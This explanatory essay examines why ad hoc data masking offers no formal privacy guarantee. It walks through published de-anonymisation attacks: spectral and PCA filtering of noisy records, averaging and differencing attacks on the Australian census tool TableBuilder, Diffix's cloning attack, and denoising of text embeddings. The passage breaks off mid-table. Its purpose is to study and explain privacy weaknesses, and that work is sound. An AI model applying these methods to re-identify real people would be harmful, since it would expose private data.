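# Why ad hoc data masking gives no formal privacy guarantee, and what differential privacy costs

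## What masking is meant to do, and what a guarantee would have to say

Data masking means changing data before release so that individual values are harder to read. Statistical agencies mask survey files, hospitals mask patient records, and companies mask customer data before they hand it to analysts or train models on it. The data holder wants others to learn patterns in the data, such as how income rises with age, without learning what any one person earns. Many methods rely on chance. For example, the holder might add random numbers to the data, or run every record through a randomly chosen function and keep the function secret.

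Masking is ad hoc when its users have no proved limit on what an attacker can learn, and judge it instead by how scrambled the result looks, by experience, or by its resistance to the attacks they know of. Differential privacy, defined in 2006, requires such a limit. The primer *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) explains that anyone who sees the result should infer essentially the same about a person whether or not that person's data was included. Ad hoc masking and differential privacy often use the same noise, so an outsider cannot tell which one a data holder has applied from the presence of randomness alone.

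### Six incomes, masked in two ways

The people below are invented. Each row is a record, and age and income are its attributes. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Person | Age | Income | Income after noise addition | Age and income after a secret rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34 | 42 | 55 | −13.2, 52.4 |
| Ben | 51 | 58 | 49 | −15.8, 75.6 |
| Carla | 29 | 36 | 53 | −11.4, 44.8 |
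| David | 62 | 74 | 70 | −22.0, 94.0 |
| Elif | 45 | 50 | 34 | −13.0, 66.0 |
| Farid | 38 | 340 | 351 | −249.2, 234.4 |

To make the noise column, the holder drew a separate random number between −20 and 20 for each person and added it to that person's income. Elif now seems to earn the least of the six, though Carla actually does. The average moved only from 100 to 102 because the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and they would cancel far better in a table of six thousand people. Farid's income still stands out, so anyone who knows that he has the big salary can learn it to within 20.

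The last column shows a random transform. The holder treated each person's age and income as a point on a plane and rotated all the points by the same secret angle. The first new number is 0.6 × age − 0.8 × income, and the second is 0.8 × age + 0.6 × income. Ana's −13.2 looks like neither an age nor an income, but rotation preserves the distances between points. Ana and Ben are 23.3 units apart both before and after it, so an analyst can still group similar people together.

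In *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods*, Liu, Giannella and Kargupta write these two families as Y = X + R and Y = MX, where X is the original table, Y is the released table, R is a table of random noise, and M is a matrix the holder chooses for its useful properties. Choosing a rotation for M preserves distances exactly. Other random transforms include projections onto fewer dimensions, shuffles and untrained neural networks.

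The holder can also keep the true records and add noise only to the statistics it publishes, such as the average. *Introduction & Core Concepts*, a guide from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, notes that for the same protection, this gives more accurate results than releasing noisy records, but people must trust the holder with their real data.

Publishing only exact averages, without any records, is also unsafe. Suppose the holder announces an average of 52 for the first five people and, once Farid has joined, an average of 100 for all six. Six times 100 minus five times 52 is 340, which is Farid's income. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an imaginary company of 25 people hires one more and its average salary rises from $500,000 to $505,000, revealing that the new employee earns $630,000.

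### From official statistics to data mining

Masking developed in government statistics as statistical disclosure control. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) says that census staff once protected published tables by "eyeballing" them for revealing figures, then adopted more complex statistical techniques as the risks grew. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, describe the usual process as trial and error. The agency picks a method, such as noise addition, tries a setting, and measures how much useful information the masked file has lost and how often the agency can still identify someone in it. It then adjusts the setting and repeats the process until both figures look acceptable.

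*Method for Limiting Disclosure in Microdata Based on Random Noise and Transformation* (Kim, 1986) describes an early Census Bureau scheme that added noise to earnings data and then rescaled the result to restore the original mean and variance. Kim knew of an experiment by Paass that had found noise alone insufficient against re-identification, and intended the rescaling to add protection. The paper proves several theorems about the usefulness of the masked data, showing that under stated conditions a regression on it gives, on average, the same coefficients as one on the original data. But Kim wrote that the scheme's power to limit disclosure "has not been tested", and planned an experiment.

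Computer scientists took up the idea in 2000, when Agrawal and Srikant's *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* asked whether a company could train an accurate model without seeing accurate records. They imagined each web user's browser adding noise to sensitive values before sending them. The company would know the distribution of the noise (uniform between −20 and 20, for example) but not the number drawn for any one user.

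Their method first recovers the distribution of the original values, meaning what share of people fall in each income band. It starts from a guess that all values are equally common. A masked income of 34 could have come from any true income between 14 and 54, so the procedure spreads that record's weight over those values, giving more to the ones that are common in the current estimate. It does this for every record, averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. In symbols, with n masked values w₁ to wₙ, g for the known noise density and f for the current estimate, the new estimate at a value a is

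(1/n) × Σᵢ [ g(wᵢ − a) f(a) / Σ_z g(wᵢ − z) f(z) ],

where the inner sum runs over all possible original values z.

Agrawal and Srikant then used the recovered distributions to train decision trees, which sort records through a chain of yes-or-no tests such as "salary under 50,000". They used 100,000 synthetic records and five classification tasks. With moderate noise, the trees were nearly as accurate as trees trained on the original data. With noise wide enough to cover an attribute's whole range, the better versions of the method stayed within 5 percentage points of the original accuracy on three tasks and within 15 on the other two. This result led to much later work. Data mining researchers began using random transforms by matrix multiplication a few years afterwards.

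### Measuring privacy by the width of an interval

Agrawal and Srikant measured privacy at the 95% level by the width of the interval in which an observer can place the original value with 95% confidence. For uniform noise between −α and α, the width is 0.95 × 2α, or 38 ($38,000) for the table's noise. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ, it is 3.92σ. They quoted the width as a percentage of the attribute's range. Salaries in their experiments ran from 20,000 to 150,000, so "50% privacy" meant an interval 65,000 wide, and "100% privacy" meant one as wide as the full range.

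The formula's weakness is that it depends only on the noise. A year later, Agrawal and Aggarwal gave a counterexample in *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms*. Half of the original values lie between 0 and 1 and the other half between 4 and 5, and the holder adds uniform noise between −1 and 1. By the interval measure, privacy at full confidence is 2. But given enough data, the recovery procedure reveals the two clusters, and an observer can then place any masked value between −1 and 2 in the lower cluster and any between 3 and 6 in the upper one. The true interval is therefore at most 1 wide, half the width the measure gives, and for a masked value of −0.5 it is only 0.5 wide.

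So the output that made the scheme useful also revealed part of what the noise was hiding. Agrawal and Aggarwal proposed a replacement based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which takes the recovered distribution into account. In their example, the remaining privacy by this measure is 0.84. This is a better number, but it is an average over all the masked values, so a few people can still have hardly any protection when the average is good. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between any of the proposed privacy measures and how well actual attacks recovered the data.

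Agrawal and Srikant claimed that "we reconstruct distributions, not individual records, thus preserving privacy of individual records". This conclusion assumes that other people with the same masked file won't recover individual records either. The paper doesn't prove this or report an experiment in which someone tries to recover a record.

### What attackers want and what they already know

Auxiliary information is anything an attacker knows from outside the release, even something as simple as the range of the values. From Elif's masked income of 34, an attacker can infer only that her true income is between 14 and 54. If the attacker also knows that nobody in the group earns less than 36, the range narrows to between 36 and 54.

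The best-known case involved no noise. In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, released medical data without names, addresses or social security numbers. It had not considered that someone could match the data to a voter roll. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20. According to Fioretto and colleagues, six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of those were men, and only one of the three lived in his postal code. Sweeney identified the governor's medical records and sent them to him.

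Attackers have different goals. Sweeney matched a nameless record to a person. A reconstruction attack estimates the original records from released data or statistics, for instance by estimating the table's true column from the noisy one. *Synthetic Data* (2022) describes such attacks as targeting any or all of the records, so they need not single out a particular person. Even random guessing will get a few records exactly right, so a fair test has to measure how much better the attacker does with the release than without it.

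In membership inference, an attacker tries only to find out whether a given person's record was in the data. Sometimes that is enough to do harm. If the six people were patients at an HIV clinic, their presence in the file would reveal the diagnosis.

How much this matters in general is in dispute. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed prominent membership attacks on machine-learning classifiers and judged them a weak threat under realistic conditions. Part of their argument is that too many of the people an attack flags may not have been in the data. If one candidate in ten was in the data, and an attack flags 10% of those who were and 1% of those who were not, just over half of the flagged people were in the data. Each of them can therefore plausibly deny having been in it. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack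 reliable only if at least 95% of its flags are right.

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives a theoretical route from membership inference to recovering the training records. Membership also matters regardless of how well today's attacks work, because an attacker who extracts from a release something that only Farid's record could have supplied has also learned that Farid was in it. A strict limit on membership inference therefore limits the more damaging attacks too.

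### What makes a guarantee formal

To give a formal guarantee, the data holder has to state what the attacker may know and do, set a limit on a specific quantity, and prove that the quantity stays under that limit for every attacker who fits the description. Fioretto and colleagues trace many of the privacy failures of the past three decades to methods whose designers never specified which attacks the methods were meant to resist.

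What a guarantee bounds matters as much as whether the bound is proved. Under k-anonymity, a rule from 1998, every record must share its identifying attributes, such as postal area and age band, with at least k − 1 others. An attacker who knows those attributes then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right record. The bound is valid, but it doesn't limit what the attacker can learn without finding the record. Fioretto and colleagues give an example with k = 4 in which all four people in a group have a "fair" credit score, so the attacker learns that Marcia, one of the four, has a fair score. A company then releases a second 4-anonymous table that also includes her. Only one score, 613, appears in both of her groups, so it must be hers. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who defend k-anonymity, answer the first problem by also requiring varied confidential values within each group. The second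 problem arises because the bound covers only one release at a time.

A data holder cannot publish an informative release and also bound everything that an attacker learns about a person from it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed roughly that bound as a goal, and *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains why no informative release can meet it. Suppose an attacker already knows that Gita, who is not in the table, earns exactly half the average income of the six people who are. Any accurate average reveals Gita's income, and masking the six records can prevent that only by ruining the average. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *A refreshment stirred not shaken*, conclude that a data holder can only limit what people gain from a release relative to what they could work out from other sources.

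"No known attack succeeds" is a much weaker statement than a proof, because it covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. This matters because data holders can't take back a release. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search histories of 650,000 users without their names. The *New York Times* soon identified one of them and AOL withdrew the file, but as Nissim and colleagues point out, copies stayed online. Someone who devises a better attack ten years from now can run it on the old file, with ten more years of auxiliary information. A proof therefore has to cover future attacks too. GovTech notes that the proof behind differential privacy does, since it assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge.

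The guarantee also does not depend on keeping the method secret. Older techniques often do, so agencies conceal how heavily they have altered the data, which leaves honest analysts unsure how far to trust their results.

Repeated releases are even harder to judge by experience. According to *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), agencies using traditional methods have no feasible way to formally assess the accumulated risk of everything they publish, and rely on rules of thumb such as a minimum number of records behind each figure. The averages of 52 and 100 that exposed Farid's income would pass such a rule if the minimum were five or lower.

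A formal guarantee can set a limit so loose that it protects nobody. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that this happens with differential privacy when its users loosen the limit to keep their results accurate. In their view, the data holder then has to go back to measuring the risk on the finished release, as the statistical agencies did.

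## Noise added to each record, and how it is filtered out

In *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques* (2003), Kargupta, Datta and colleagues tried to recover individual records from masked files, a test missing from Agrawal and Srikant's paper. Using only the masked file and the distribution of the noise, they came close to the original values on several datasets.

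The released table is again Y = X + R, with m records and n attributes. Each entry of the noise table R is a separate random number with mean zero and variance σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. The draws are independent, so learning the number added to Ana's age wouldn't help anyone work out the number added to her income. When the attributes are correlated, this independence lets an attacker remove most of the noise.

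### Why correlated attributes expose the data

Suppose an electricity company releases 25 monthly readings for each of 2,500 households, after adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 units to every reading. Each month has its own average, higher in winter than in summer. One common factor, the size of the home, puts each household above or below the average by the same amount every month, and this amount has a standard deviation of 20 units across households.

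If a household always uses 30 units more than average, its 25 masked readings are also about 30 above the monthly averages, each with its own error of around 10. Because the company adds fresh noise to the same difference each month, an attacker who averages the 25 differences gets 30 with an error of about 10/√25 = 2.

Real attributes aren't related this neatly, and the attacker may not know in advance which ones vary together, but can find out from their covariances. The covariance of two attributes is the average, over all records, of the product of their differences from their means. It is large and positive when the same people tend to be high on both, and near zero when the attributes are unrelated. A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of attributes, with each attribute's variance on the diagonal.

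The matrix also describes the shape of the data when each record is treated as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. The points form a cloud, usually long in some directions and thin in others. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. The second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on, until there are as many directions as attributes. Each direction's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it.

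The true readings in the example all lie on one straight line in 25-dimensional space. The variance along the line is 25 × 400 = 10,000, and in the other 24 directions it is zero. Independent noise forms a round cloud with a variance of 100 in every direction. Since the noise is unrelated to the data, the two covariance matrices add up:

Σ_Y = Σ_X + σ²I,

where Σ_Y and Σ_X are the covariance matrices of the masked and the original data, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The masked file therefore has a variance of 10,100 in one direction and 100 in each of the others. An attacker who knows that σ² is 100 can tell that those 24 directions hold only noise, and can discard them.

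### Filtering step by step

In a real file, the noise eigenvalues will vary by chance around 100. According to random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of pure noise in a large table lie between σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², where Q = m/n is the number of records per attribute. The electricity file has Q = 100, so its noise eigenvalues should lie between 81 and 121, and a direction with a variance above 121 must contain some data.

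Kargupta and colleagues built their attack, spectral filtering, on this upper limit. Liu and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Subtract each attribute's average from its column.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the masked file, its eigenvalues and their directions.
3. Keep the k directions whose eigenvalues are above σ²(1 + 1/√Q)².
4. Project every masked record onto the kept directions, which removes whatever lies in the others, and add the averages back.

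If V is the matrix whose columns are the kept directions and each record is a column of Y, the estimate in step 4 is VVᵀY, before the averages are added back. In the electricity file, V is a single column with 1/5 in all 25 places, so multiplying by VVᵀ replaces each of a household's 25 differences with their average. The general method therefore does the same averaging without requiring anyone to specify that the months are alike.

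Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, concluded that correlation among the attributes is the main factor in how easily a file can be filtered. Their method, principal component analysis (PCA) filtering, is more direct. The attacker subtracts σ² from each diagonal entry of the masked covariance matrix to estimate Σ_X, then keeps the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. The subtraction lowers every eigenvalue by σ² without changing the directions, so the two methods give the same answer for the same k.

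The remaining error comes from noise in the kept directions and any real variation in the discarded ones. The noise contributes a mean squared error of σ²k/n per value, because k of its n equal shares survive. For the electricity file this is 100 × 1/25 = 4, and its square root is the typical error of 2 found above. If the households had followed four separate patterns, the attacker would have to keep four directions, and the typical error from noise would rise to 10 × √(4/25) = 4.

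Keeping too many directions also makes the attacker's estimate less accurate. In *Determining error bounds for spectral filtering based reconstruction methods*, Guo, Wu and Li (2008) showed that a direction is worth keeping only if the data vary along it at least as much as the noise does. With independent noise, such a direction has an eigenvalue of at least 2σ² in the masked file, so 2σ² is the better cut-off. In their test with the heaviest noise, the original cut-off kept six directions and gave a worse estimate than guessing zero for every value. The 2σ² cut-off kept two and did slightly better than guessing zero.

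### How much the filter recovers

Kargupta and colleagues used an artificial file with 300 records and 35 attributes as their main test. Each attribute followed a regular pattern down the file, such as a sine wave, a square wave or a triangle, to which they added Gaussian noise. With so few records per attribute, the noise threshold is about 1.8σ², so weak patterns are harder to tell from chance than in the electricity file. The filter still tracked the individual values closely. Its accuracy depended on the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the data divided by the variance of the noise). Recovery was reasonably good down to a ratio of about 1, but below that the errors were too large for the estimates to be useful.

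They also recovered a single column of data, a sound recording masked at a ratio of 1.3. They cut the masked recording into pieces of equal length, treated each piece as a separate attribute, and ran the filter on the resulting table. The estimate followed the original waveform closely. Even a data holder who releases only one attribute may therefore expose correlations that can be exploited, if the order of the values carries information.

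The filter recovered the Ionosphere data poorly at a ratio of about 1.1, similar to the artificial file's. The data are real radar measurements with a large random component of their own. Dutta, Kargupta and colleagues explain in *Analysis Of Privacy Preserving Random Perturbation Techniques* that the filter removes random variation whether it came from the masking or was already in the data. Kargupta and colleagues suggested that data miners may not need that random part, but it can matter a great deal for privacy, because the part of a record that follows no general pattern may be exactly what a person wants to hide.

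Dutta and colleagues extended the attack to yes-or-no data, including networks of who is linked to whom that had been masked by adding and deleting links at random. They reported that the filter could still estimate the original network accurately. They also argued that once there is too much noise for the filter to work, a data mining algorithm will struggle to find accurate patterns too.

A signal-to-noise ratio of 1 is not a general safety limit. If the electricity company quadrupled its noise to a standard deviation of 40, the ratio for each reading would fall to 0.25. But the data would have a variance of 10,000 in the one direction in which they vary, against 1,600 for the noise, and filtering would cut the typical error from 40 to 8. The noise would need a standard deviation of 100, five times that of the readings, before the attacker did no better than guessing the monthly average.

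Guo and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment. They built a file like the 2003 one but with 30,000 records, in which six independent patterns generate all 35 attributes. They measured relative error, which is the size of the errors in the whole table divided by the size of the data. An attacker who guesses zero for every value has a relative error of 1. When the noise gave the masked file a relative error of 1.178, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.7, filtering reduced the error to 0.450. When they added more noise, raising the masked file's relative error to 2.985, the filter's lowest error was 0.956.

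Guo and colleagues also proved bounds on the filter's error. The upper bound depends on the gap between the smallest eigenvalue the attacker keeps and the largest one discarded, since noise tilts the estimated directions more when the gap is narrow. An attacker who knows the noise can calculate this bound without seeing the original data, and so learn how large the overall error could be. The later *Uniform error bound for PCA matrix denoising* (2023) also assumes such a gap and gives a uniform error bound that shrinks at the best possible rate.

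Guo and colleagues proposed that data holders use the lower bound to decide how much noise to add. The bound equals the variation in the original data outside the k directions in which the data vary most, and no estimate confined to k directions can have a smaller error. The theorem covers only this class of attack and does not apply to an attacker whose estimate uses every direction to some degree.

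### Using the distribution of the values

The second method in Huang and colleagues' paper, a Bayesian estimate, is such an attack. It asks which original record is most probable given the masked one, and so combines the masked values with what the attacker knows about the population. Statisticians call the answer the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. When the data and the noise are both Gaussian, it has an exact formula:

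x̂ = (Σ_X⁻¹ + I/σ²)⁻¹ (Σ_X⁻¹μ + y/σ²),

where y is a person's masked record, x̂ is the estimate of the original and μ is the vector of averages.

For a single attribute, the attacker's estimate is a weighted average of the masked value and the population mean. Suppose the electricity company had released only one month, and a household's masked reading is 50 above average. The true readings have a variance of 400 and the noise has a variance of 100, so the masked value gets a weight of 400/500 = 0.8. The estimate is therefore 40 above average, with a typical error of 8.9, compared with 10 for the masked reading. The attacker gets this small improvement without using any correlated attributes.

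With many attributes, the same weighting applies along each principal direction. If the data have variance λ along a direction, the masked value gets a weight of λ/(λ + σ²). In the 25-month file, this weight is 0.99 for the one direction that carries data and zero for all the others. The Bayesian estimate can therefore give a direction partial weight, whereas spectral filtering keeps or drops it entirely. The weight is one half when λ equals σ², which is the cutoff in the 2σ² rule.

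Liu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the data are Gaussian and that the attacker knows their distribution. The attacker can estimate the means and covariances from the masked file, as in PCA filtering, but the shape of the distribution is a harder problem. If the shape is known but not Gaussian, the attacker usually has to search numerically for the most probable value. An attacker who knows nothing about the distribution and treats all values as equally likely gets back the masked value unchanged.

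When the distribution has gaps, an attacker can learn more from its shape than from any averaging. This is the distribution attack, illustrated earlier by Agrawal and Aggarwal's two-cluster example. In Liu and colleagues' version, a masked value of 1 means the original lies in [0, 2]. If the recovered distribution has no values between 1 and 5, that range narrows to [0, 1].

With several attributes, the attacker can look for combinations of narrow ranges that contain very few people. Someone with an ordinary age and an ordinary income may still have a rare combination of the two, which makes them easier to identify than they appear to be in the masked file.

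### Noise with the same correlations as the data

Spectral and PCA filtering succeed because the noise is spread over all directions, while the data are concentrated in fewer. One defense is to add noise with correlations similar to those of the data. Kargupta and colleagues suggested exploring "colored" (correlated) noise, and Huang and colleagues developed a scheme and tested it against their own two attacks. Both attacks became less accurate as the noise's correlations came closer to the data's.

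In the full version of the scheme, the noise has the covariance matrix βΣ_X, where the data holder chooses β to set the amount of noise. The masked data then have the covariance matrix (1 + β)Σ_X. Every variance and covariance grows by the same factor, so the correlation between any two attributes doesn't change, and honest analysts can still calculate it from the masked data. In the electricity file, the company would now draw one random number for each household and add it to all 25 readings. Averaging the readings no longer removes the noise, and the filter's error stays at 10. A Bayesian attacker can still shrink each record towards the average by a factor of 1/(1 + β), but with the numbers used here that only lowers the error to 8.9.

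Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of noise on their artificial file and on six numerical attributes of the Adult data, a standard real dataset with 32,561 records. The table gives relative errors and, for the filter, shows the best result across all numbers of kept directions.

| Data | Noise | Error of the masked file | Lowest error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 35 attributes | Independent, equal variance | 0.628 | 0.260 |
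| Artificial, 35 attributes | Independent, scaled to each attribute's variance | 0.628 | 0.255 |
| Artificial, 35 attributes | Correlated like the data | 0.628 | 0.627 |
| Adult, 6 attributes | Independent, equal variance | 0.326 | 0.266 |
| Adult, 6 attributes | Independent, scaled to each attribute's variance | 0.326 | 0.312 |
| Adult, 6 attributes | Correlated like the data | 0.326 | 0.317 |

On the artificial file, scaling the noise to each attribute did not hinder the filter, but matching the noise's correlations to those of the data stopped it almost completely. On the Adult data, the filter never removed much noise. With a smaller amount of equal-variance noise, it did not reduce the error of 0.172.

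Guo and colleagues found that correlated noise generally distorted the recovered distribution of the data more than independent noise of the same size did. They measured this after filtering, however, so part of the extra distortion comes from the filter's failure to remove the correlated noise. Using correlated noise also requires someone to know the correlations in the data before adding it. Nobody knows them in the setting that Agrawal and Srikant imagined, where each web user's browser masks its own record.

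Matching the correlations does not stop the distribution attack either. Liu and colleagues report that Domingo-Ferrer, Sebé and Castellà-Roca (2004), in *On the Security of Noise Addition for Privacy in Statistical Databases*, pointed out that an attacker can recover the joint distribution of all the attributes from data masked this way, and that this can still disclose people's values in some cases. Such disclosure becomes more likely as the number of attributes grows, and statistical agencies often publish files with dozens of them.

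### When filtering fails, and what that proves

Filtering removes little noise when a file has few attributes or when they are nearly unrelated, because the data vary in as many directions as the noise does. It also fails when the noise outweighs the data in every direction, when much of the original variation is itself random, and when the noise has the same correlations as the data. Having few records also makes filtering harder, since the attacker has to estimate the directions from the file.

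Even then, the masked file contains the variation that a filter discards. Suppose one household in the electricity example was away for a month and its use fell by 200 units. The filter would smooth away most of that drop as noise. But an attacker who compares the filtered record with the masked one will see a drop of nearly 200 in that month, far more than noise with a standard deviation of 10 could plausibly cause.

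An attacker may also have data from outside the file. In *Decoy*, Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026) averaged out the noise by training a model to predict the masked values from related data that the holder had shared openly.

A designer can also patch a scheme until the known attacks fail. Singh and Batten (2013), in *An Attack-Resistant Hybrid Data-Privatization Method with Low Information Loss*, examined a scheme that generates its noise from Chebyshev polynomials. They attacked 4,500 masked tables with spectral filtering, the Bayesian estimate and a third method that pools the predictions of seven data mining programs. By their measure, the three attacks recovered between 69% and 87% of the original data. After they added a rotation and a shift to the scheme, the same attacks each recovered less than 0.5%.

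They concluded that the new scheme withstands attack. But they had chosen all three attacks for use against added noise, and none of them is designed to undo a rotation. Other researchers had published attacks on rotated data by 2007, as Guo and colleagues noted in 2008. The experiment shows that the new scheme withstood these three attacks, but it gives no upper bound on what other attacks could recover.

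A recent example is noise added to text embeddings, the long lists of numbers that search engines and language software use to represent the meaning of a text. An attack called Vec2Text can turn an embedding back into readable text by guessing a text, computing the guess's embedding, and using the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to each number severely weakens the attack and hardly affects ordinary uses, so it became a common defence.

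Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explain why Vec2Text fails here. When the embedding service adds noise to every output, the difference between the target's embedding and the guess's embedding contains two separate draws of noise. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the attack ends up adjusting its guess in response to noise. Their own attack removes the noise first. It can do this because the embeddings of real texts lie close to a curved surface in the space of all possible embeddings, much as the electricity readings lie on a line, and noise pushes them off it.

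Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to move noisy embeddings back towards that surface. They used no clean embeddings in training, because a statistical formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the network's average error from noisy data alone, as long as the noise is Gaussian and the attacker knows σ. If σ is secret, an attacker can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times and measuring the spread of the returned embeddings. On BLEU, which measures how closely the recovered wording matches the original, the new attack scored about two and a half times as high as Vec2Text on the same noisy embeddings. The code is public, so anyone who kept noisy embeddings from an earlier release and can still query the model that produced them can now try the attack on them.

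## Noise added to published answers, and how many answers undo it

A data holder can keep the true records and answer questions about them, adding noise to each answer, so that an attacker has no masked file to filter. An analyst who asks how many people fit a description gets a slightly wrong count. How well this protects people depends largely on how many questions the holder will answer.

Suppose a company runs such a tool on a health survey of its 400 employees, 60 of whom have diabetes. The tool adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every answer, so an analyst who asks how many employees have diabetes might get 66 the first time and 57 the second. In an averaging attack, the analyst repeats the question many times and averages the answers, so the errors mostly cancel. The average of t answers has a typical error of 5/√t, which is 0.5 after 100 answers and 0.25 after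 400. With 400 answers, rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the true count of 60 about 95% of the time.

Two counts that identify no one separately can together reveal one person's data, just as two averages revealed Farid's income. Hugo is the only 63-year-old in the Lyon office. An attacker asks how many employees have diabetes, then asks the same about everyone except 63-year-olds in Lyon. If the true answers are 60 and 59, Hugo has diabetes. Noise helps against this differencing attack at first, because the difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of about 7 and Hugo changes it by only 1. But if the attacker averages 800 answers to each question, that standard deviation falls to 0.25.

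Returning the same noisy answer whenever the same question is asked stops an attacker from averaging out the noise by repetition. *Formal versus Empirical Approaches to Data Anonymity* (Francis, 2019) traces this idea back to 1980. But the attacker can rephrase "aged 63" as "older than 62 and younger than 64" and get a new draw of noise. The data holder can prevent this by tying the noise to the set of people counted rather than to the wording. The attacker can then split the total into different pairs of groups, such as men and women with diabetes, or people with diabetes under 40 and those 40 and over. The true counts in each pair add up to the same 60, but each group has its own noise, so the attacker can average the sums to reduce it.

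### The Australian census tool

*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes an attack on the method behind TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for tabulating census data. In the paper's model, the method adds a random whole number between −r and r to each count, reuses that number whenever a question covers the same people, and returns zero for small counts.

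An attacker can find r, the maximum noise added to each count, even if the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) keeps it secret. Without noise, the number of men in a group plus the number of women, minus the group's total, would be zero. In the published figures, the result combines the noise from all three counts, so it can't exceed 3r. The attacker computes it for many groups, takes the largest result, divides by three and rounds up. For r = 5, this gives the right value more than 95% of the time with tables for 200 groups.

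The attacker can remove the noise from a total by splitting the values of an attribute, such as suburb, into two sets and adding the noisy counts for the two sets. Twelve suburbs allow 2,047 different splits, and the true counts in each split add up to the same total. When r is 2, each noise draw has a variance of 2, so the sum of two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the sums from 200 splits reduces the standard deviation to 2/√200, or about 0.14, so rounding the average almost always gives the exact total.

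The attacker can also get the count for a single suburb by finding the exact total for a group of large suburbs with and without that suburb, then subtracting. This works even when TableBuilder would report the suburb's count as zero, because the attacker never asks about it alone. Recovering a suppressed count of 1 is especially useful. If only one man in his thirties lives in Newtown, anyone who knows him can then ask about his other attributes.

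Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on synthetic data, through an interface built on the ABS's algorithm with r = 2. They tried to recover the counts for all 107 values of one attribute. With 400 questions per value they got every count right, including six that the tool had suppressed, and with 100 they got 104 right. They also attacked the ages in the Adult dataset, with noise of up to ±5, and recovered about 93% of the 111 counts using 500 questions per age. For ethical reasons they did not attack the real census data.

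They also showed that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of questions to withstand this attack. If a tool keeps its noise within a fixed range and accepts unlimited questions, an attacker will eventually remove the noise.

In a media statement, the ABS (2019) called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It said that nobody could reconstruct the entire census database through TableBuilder because the tool doesn't contain it, and that the bureau screens users and watches for suspicious patterns of use. In another statement, the ABS said it had not told the researchers about all its safeguards. But Asghar and Kaafar had claimed to recover counts, and had written that it was unclear how anyone could rebuild the full database through such a restricted interface.

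According to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, the ABS said it had addressed the vulnerability. It had told the researchers that it planned to limit how many questions each user could ask, audit usage logs and give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data. Asghar and Kaafar thought tighter access would help but doubted that limits and audits would be enough, because a safe limit would have to be very low and an attacker can hide the attack among ordinary questions. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (2024) describes TableBuilder as still adding noise to every non-zero count and then setting small values to zero.

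### When the noise depends on who is counted

Aircloak's commercial product Diffix was a more elaborate attempt to fix the noise. It sits between a database and analysts, who can ask as many questions as they like. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found that Diffix delivered "GDPR-level anonymity", meaning anonymity that meets the standard of the EU's data protection law.

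As *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains, each condition in a question, such as "aged 63", adds two draws of noise to the answer. The static draw depends only on the condition, to prevent people from averaging the noise away. The dynamic draw also depends on exactly which people the question counts, to prevent differencing. Each draw has a standard deviation of 1, so a question with more conditions gets more noise.

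Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the dynamic noise could give people away. Suppose an attacker knows five facts about Hugo that together single him out, including his age, and wants to know whether he has diabetes. The attacker asks two questions:

1. How many people without diabetes match the four facts other than age?
2. How many of those people are not 63?

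If Hugo has diabetes, neither question counts him, so both cover the same people. The noise for the conditions they share is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the two draws for "not 63" remain, with a combined variance of 2. If Hugo does not have diabetes, the first question counts him and the second doesn't. All the dynamic noise differs between the two answers, and the variance of the difference rises to 12. A large difference therefore suggests that Hugo does not have diabetes. The attacker can collect more evidence by leaving out a different fact each time.

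A stronger version, the cloning attack, adds dummy conditions that don't change who is counted, such as "not aged 15" in a database of adults. The attacker adds the same dummy condition to both questions, notes the difference between the answers, and repeats this with other dummy conditions. If Hugo has diabetes, the noise for each dummy condition cancels and the difference stays the same, apart from rounding. If he doesn't, the difference changes with each dummy condition.

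Gadotti and colleagues built their own copy of Diffix from its published description and ran the cloning attack on four datasets, trying to infer one yes-or-no attribute per person.

| Data | Records | Attributes the attacker knows | Share of all records inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 10 | 87.0% |
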